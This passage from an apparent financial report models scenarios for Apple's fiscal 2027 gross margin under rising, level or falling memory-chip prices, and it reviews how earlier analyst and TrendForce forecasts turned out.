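How much could the margin fall? The scenarios below make these assumptions:

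- Apple sells the same devices and services as in fiscal 2026, when its revenue was $479 billion and its gross profit, without tariff refunds, was about $231 billion.
- The memory in those devices cost $20 billion in fiscal 2026.
- At December-quarter prices, the same memory costs $40 billion a year, of which $13 billion falls in the holiday quarter and $9 billion in each of the others.
- Higher device prices bring in another $14 billion, or about 4% of device revenue.
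- From January, Apple's memory costs rise 15% a quarter, stay level or fall 15% a quarter.

Both memory totals are invented. The $40 billion figure was chosen so that the middle case matches Apple's forecast for the December quarter.

| | Fiscal 2026 | 2027: memory keeps rising | 2027: memory levels off | 2027: memory falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cost | $20 billion | $49 billion | $40 billion | $33 billion |
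| Revenue | $479 billion | $493 billion | $493 billion | $493 billion |
| Gross profit | $231 billion | $216 billion | $225 billion | $232 billion |
| Gross margin | 48.2% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.1% |

Even if memory prices fall, Apple's margin would be about a percentage point lower than in fiscal 2026. By January, Apple will have sold about a third of the year's devices, and memory will still be more expensive than it was at the start of fiscal 2026. The benefit of lower prices would also arrive later than the table shows, because Apple would first use up the expensive chips it has in stock. The same delay protected its margin when prices were rising.

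TrendForce forecasts small price increases for DRAM and falling prices for NAND flash in 2027, which would put Apple close to the middle case. A 15% quarterly rise is well above anything TrendForce expects for the year, but the prices Apple pays could rise faster than the average if it is still losing its discount.

If memory prices keep rising, Apple could raise its own prices again. Another $9 billion from customers would restore gross profit to the middle-case level of $225 billion, but the margin would be only 44.8%. This assumes that higher prices don't reduce sales. In the middle case, each 1% drop in device sales would reduce gross profit by about $1.3 billion. The margin would barely change, because services would make up more of the remaining revenue.

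Every $5 billion added to the memory cost lowers the margin by about one point, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumption. If services grew 8.5% at their current margin of about 76%, the margin in the middle case would rise by about 0.7 points, not counting any extra cost from Siri AI.

### How earlier forecasts fared

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Analysts, June: Apple's fiscal 2026 gross margin above 48% | About 48.8%, or 48.2% without tariff refunds |
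| Wamsi Mohan of BofA Securities, June: iPhone Pro prices up $200 | Starting prices up $100 |
| TrendForce, October: NAND flash up 15–20% in the fourth quarter | TrendForce cut this to 8–13% in November |

iClarified reported both of the June forecasts, and Evertiq the October one. The margin forecast was right, but tariff refunds provided most of the room to spare.

TrendForce's DRAM forecasts were far too low while price growth was accelerating in late 2025 and early 2026. Its forecast for the third quarter of 2026 was accurate, but its October forecast for NAND flash was too high once demand weakened. Forecasters tend to miss turning points because they rely on what buyers and sellers currently expect. TrendForce's date for the first DRAM price fall is more than a year away, so it could easily be several quarters too early or too late.

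In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. That would more than double their spending on memory and cut spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, by about 9%. The forecast looked doubtful from the start, because cloud companies need all of these to open a data center and would be unlikely to buy so much more memory while spending less on the rest. In November, TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND flash, though it still expected DRAM revenue to grow 69% and NAND flash revenue 29%.
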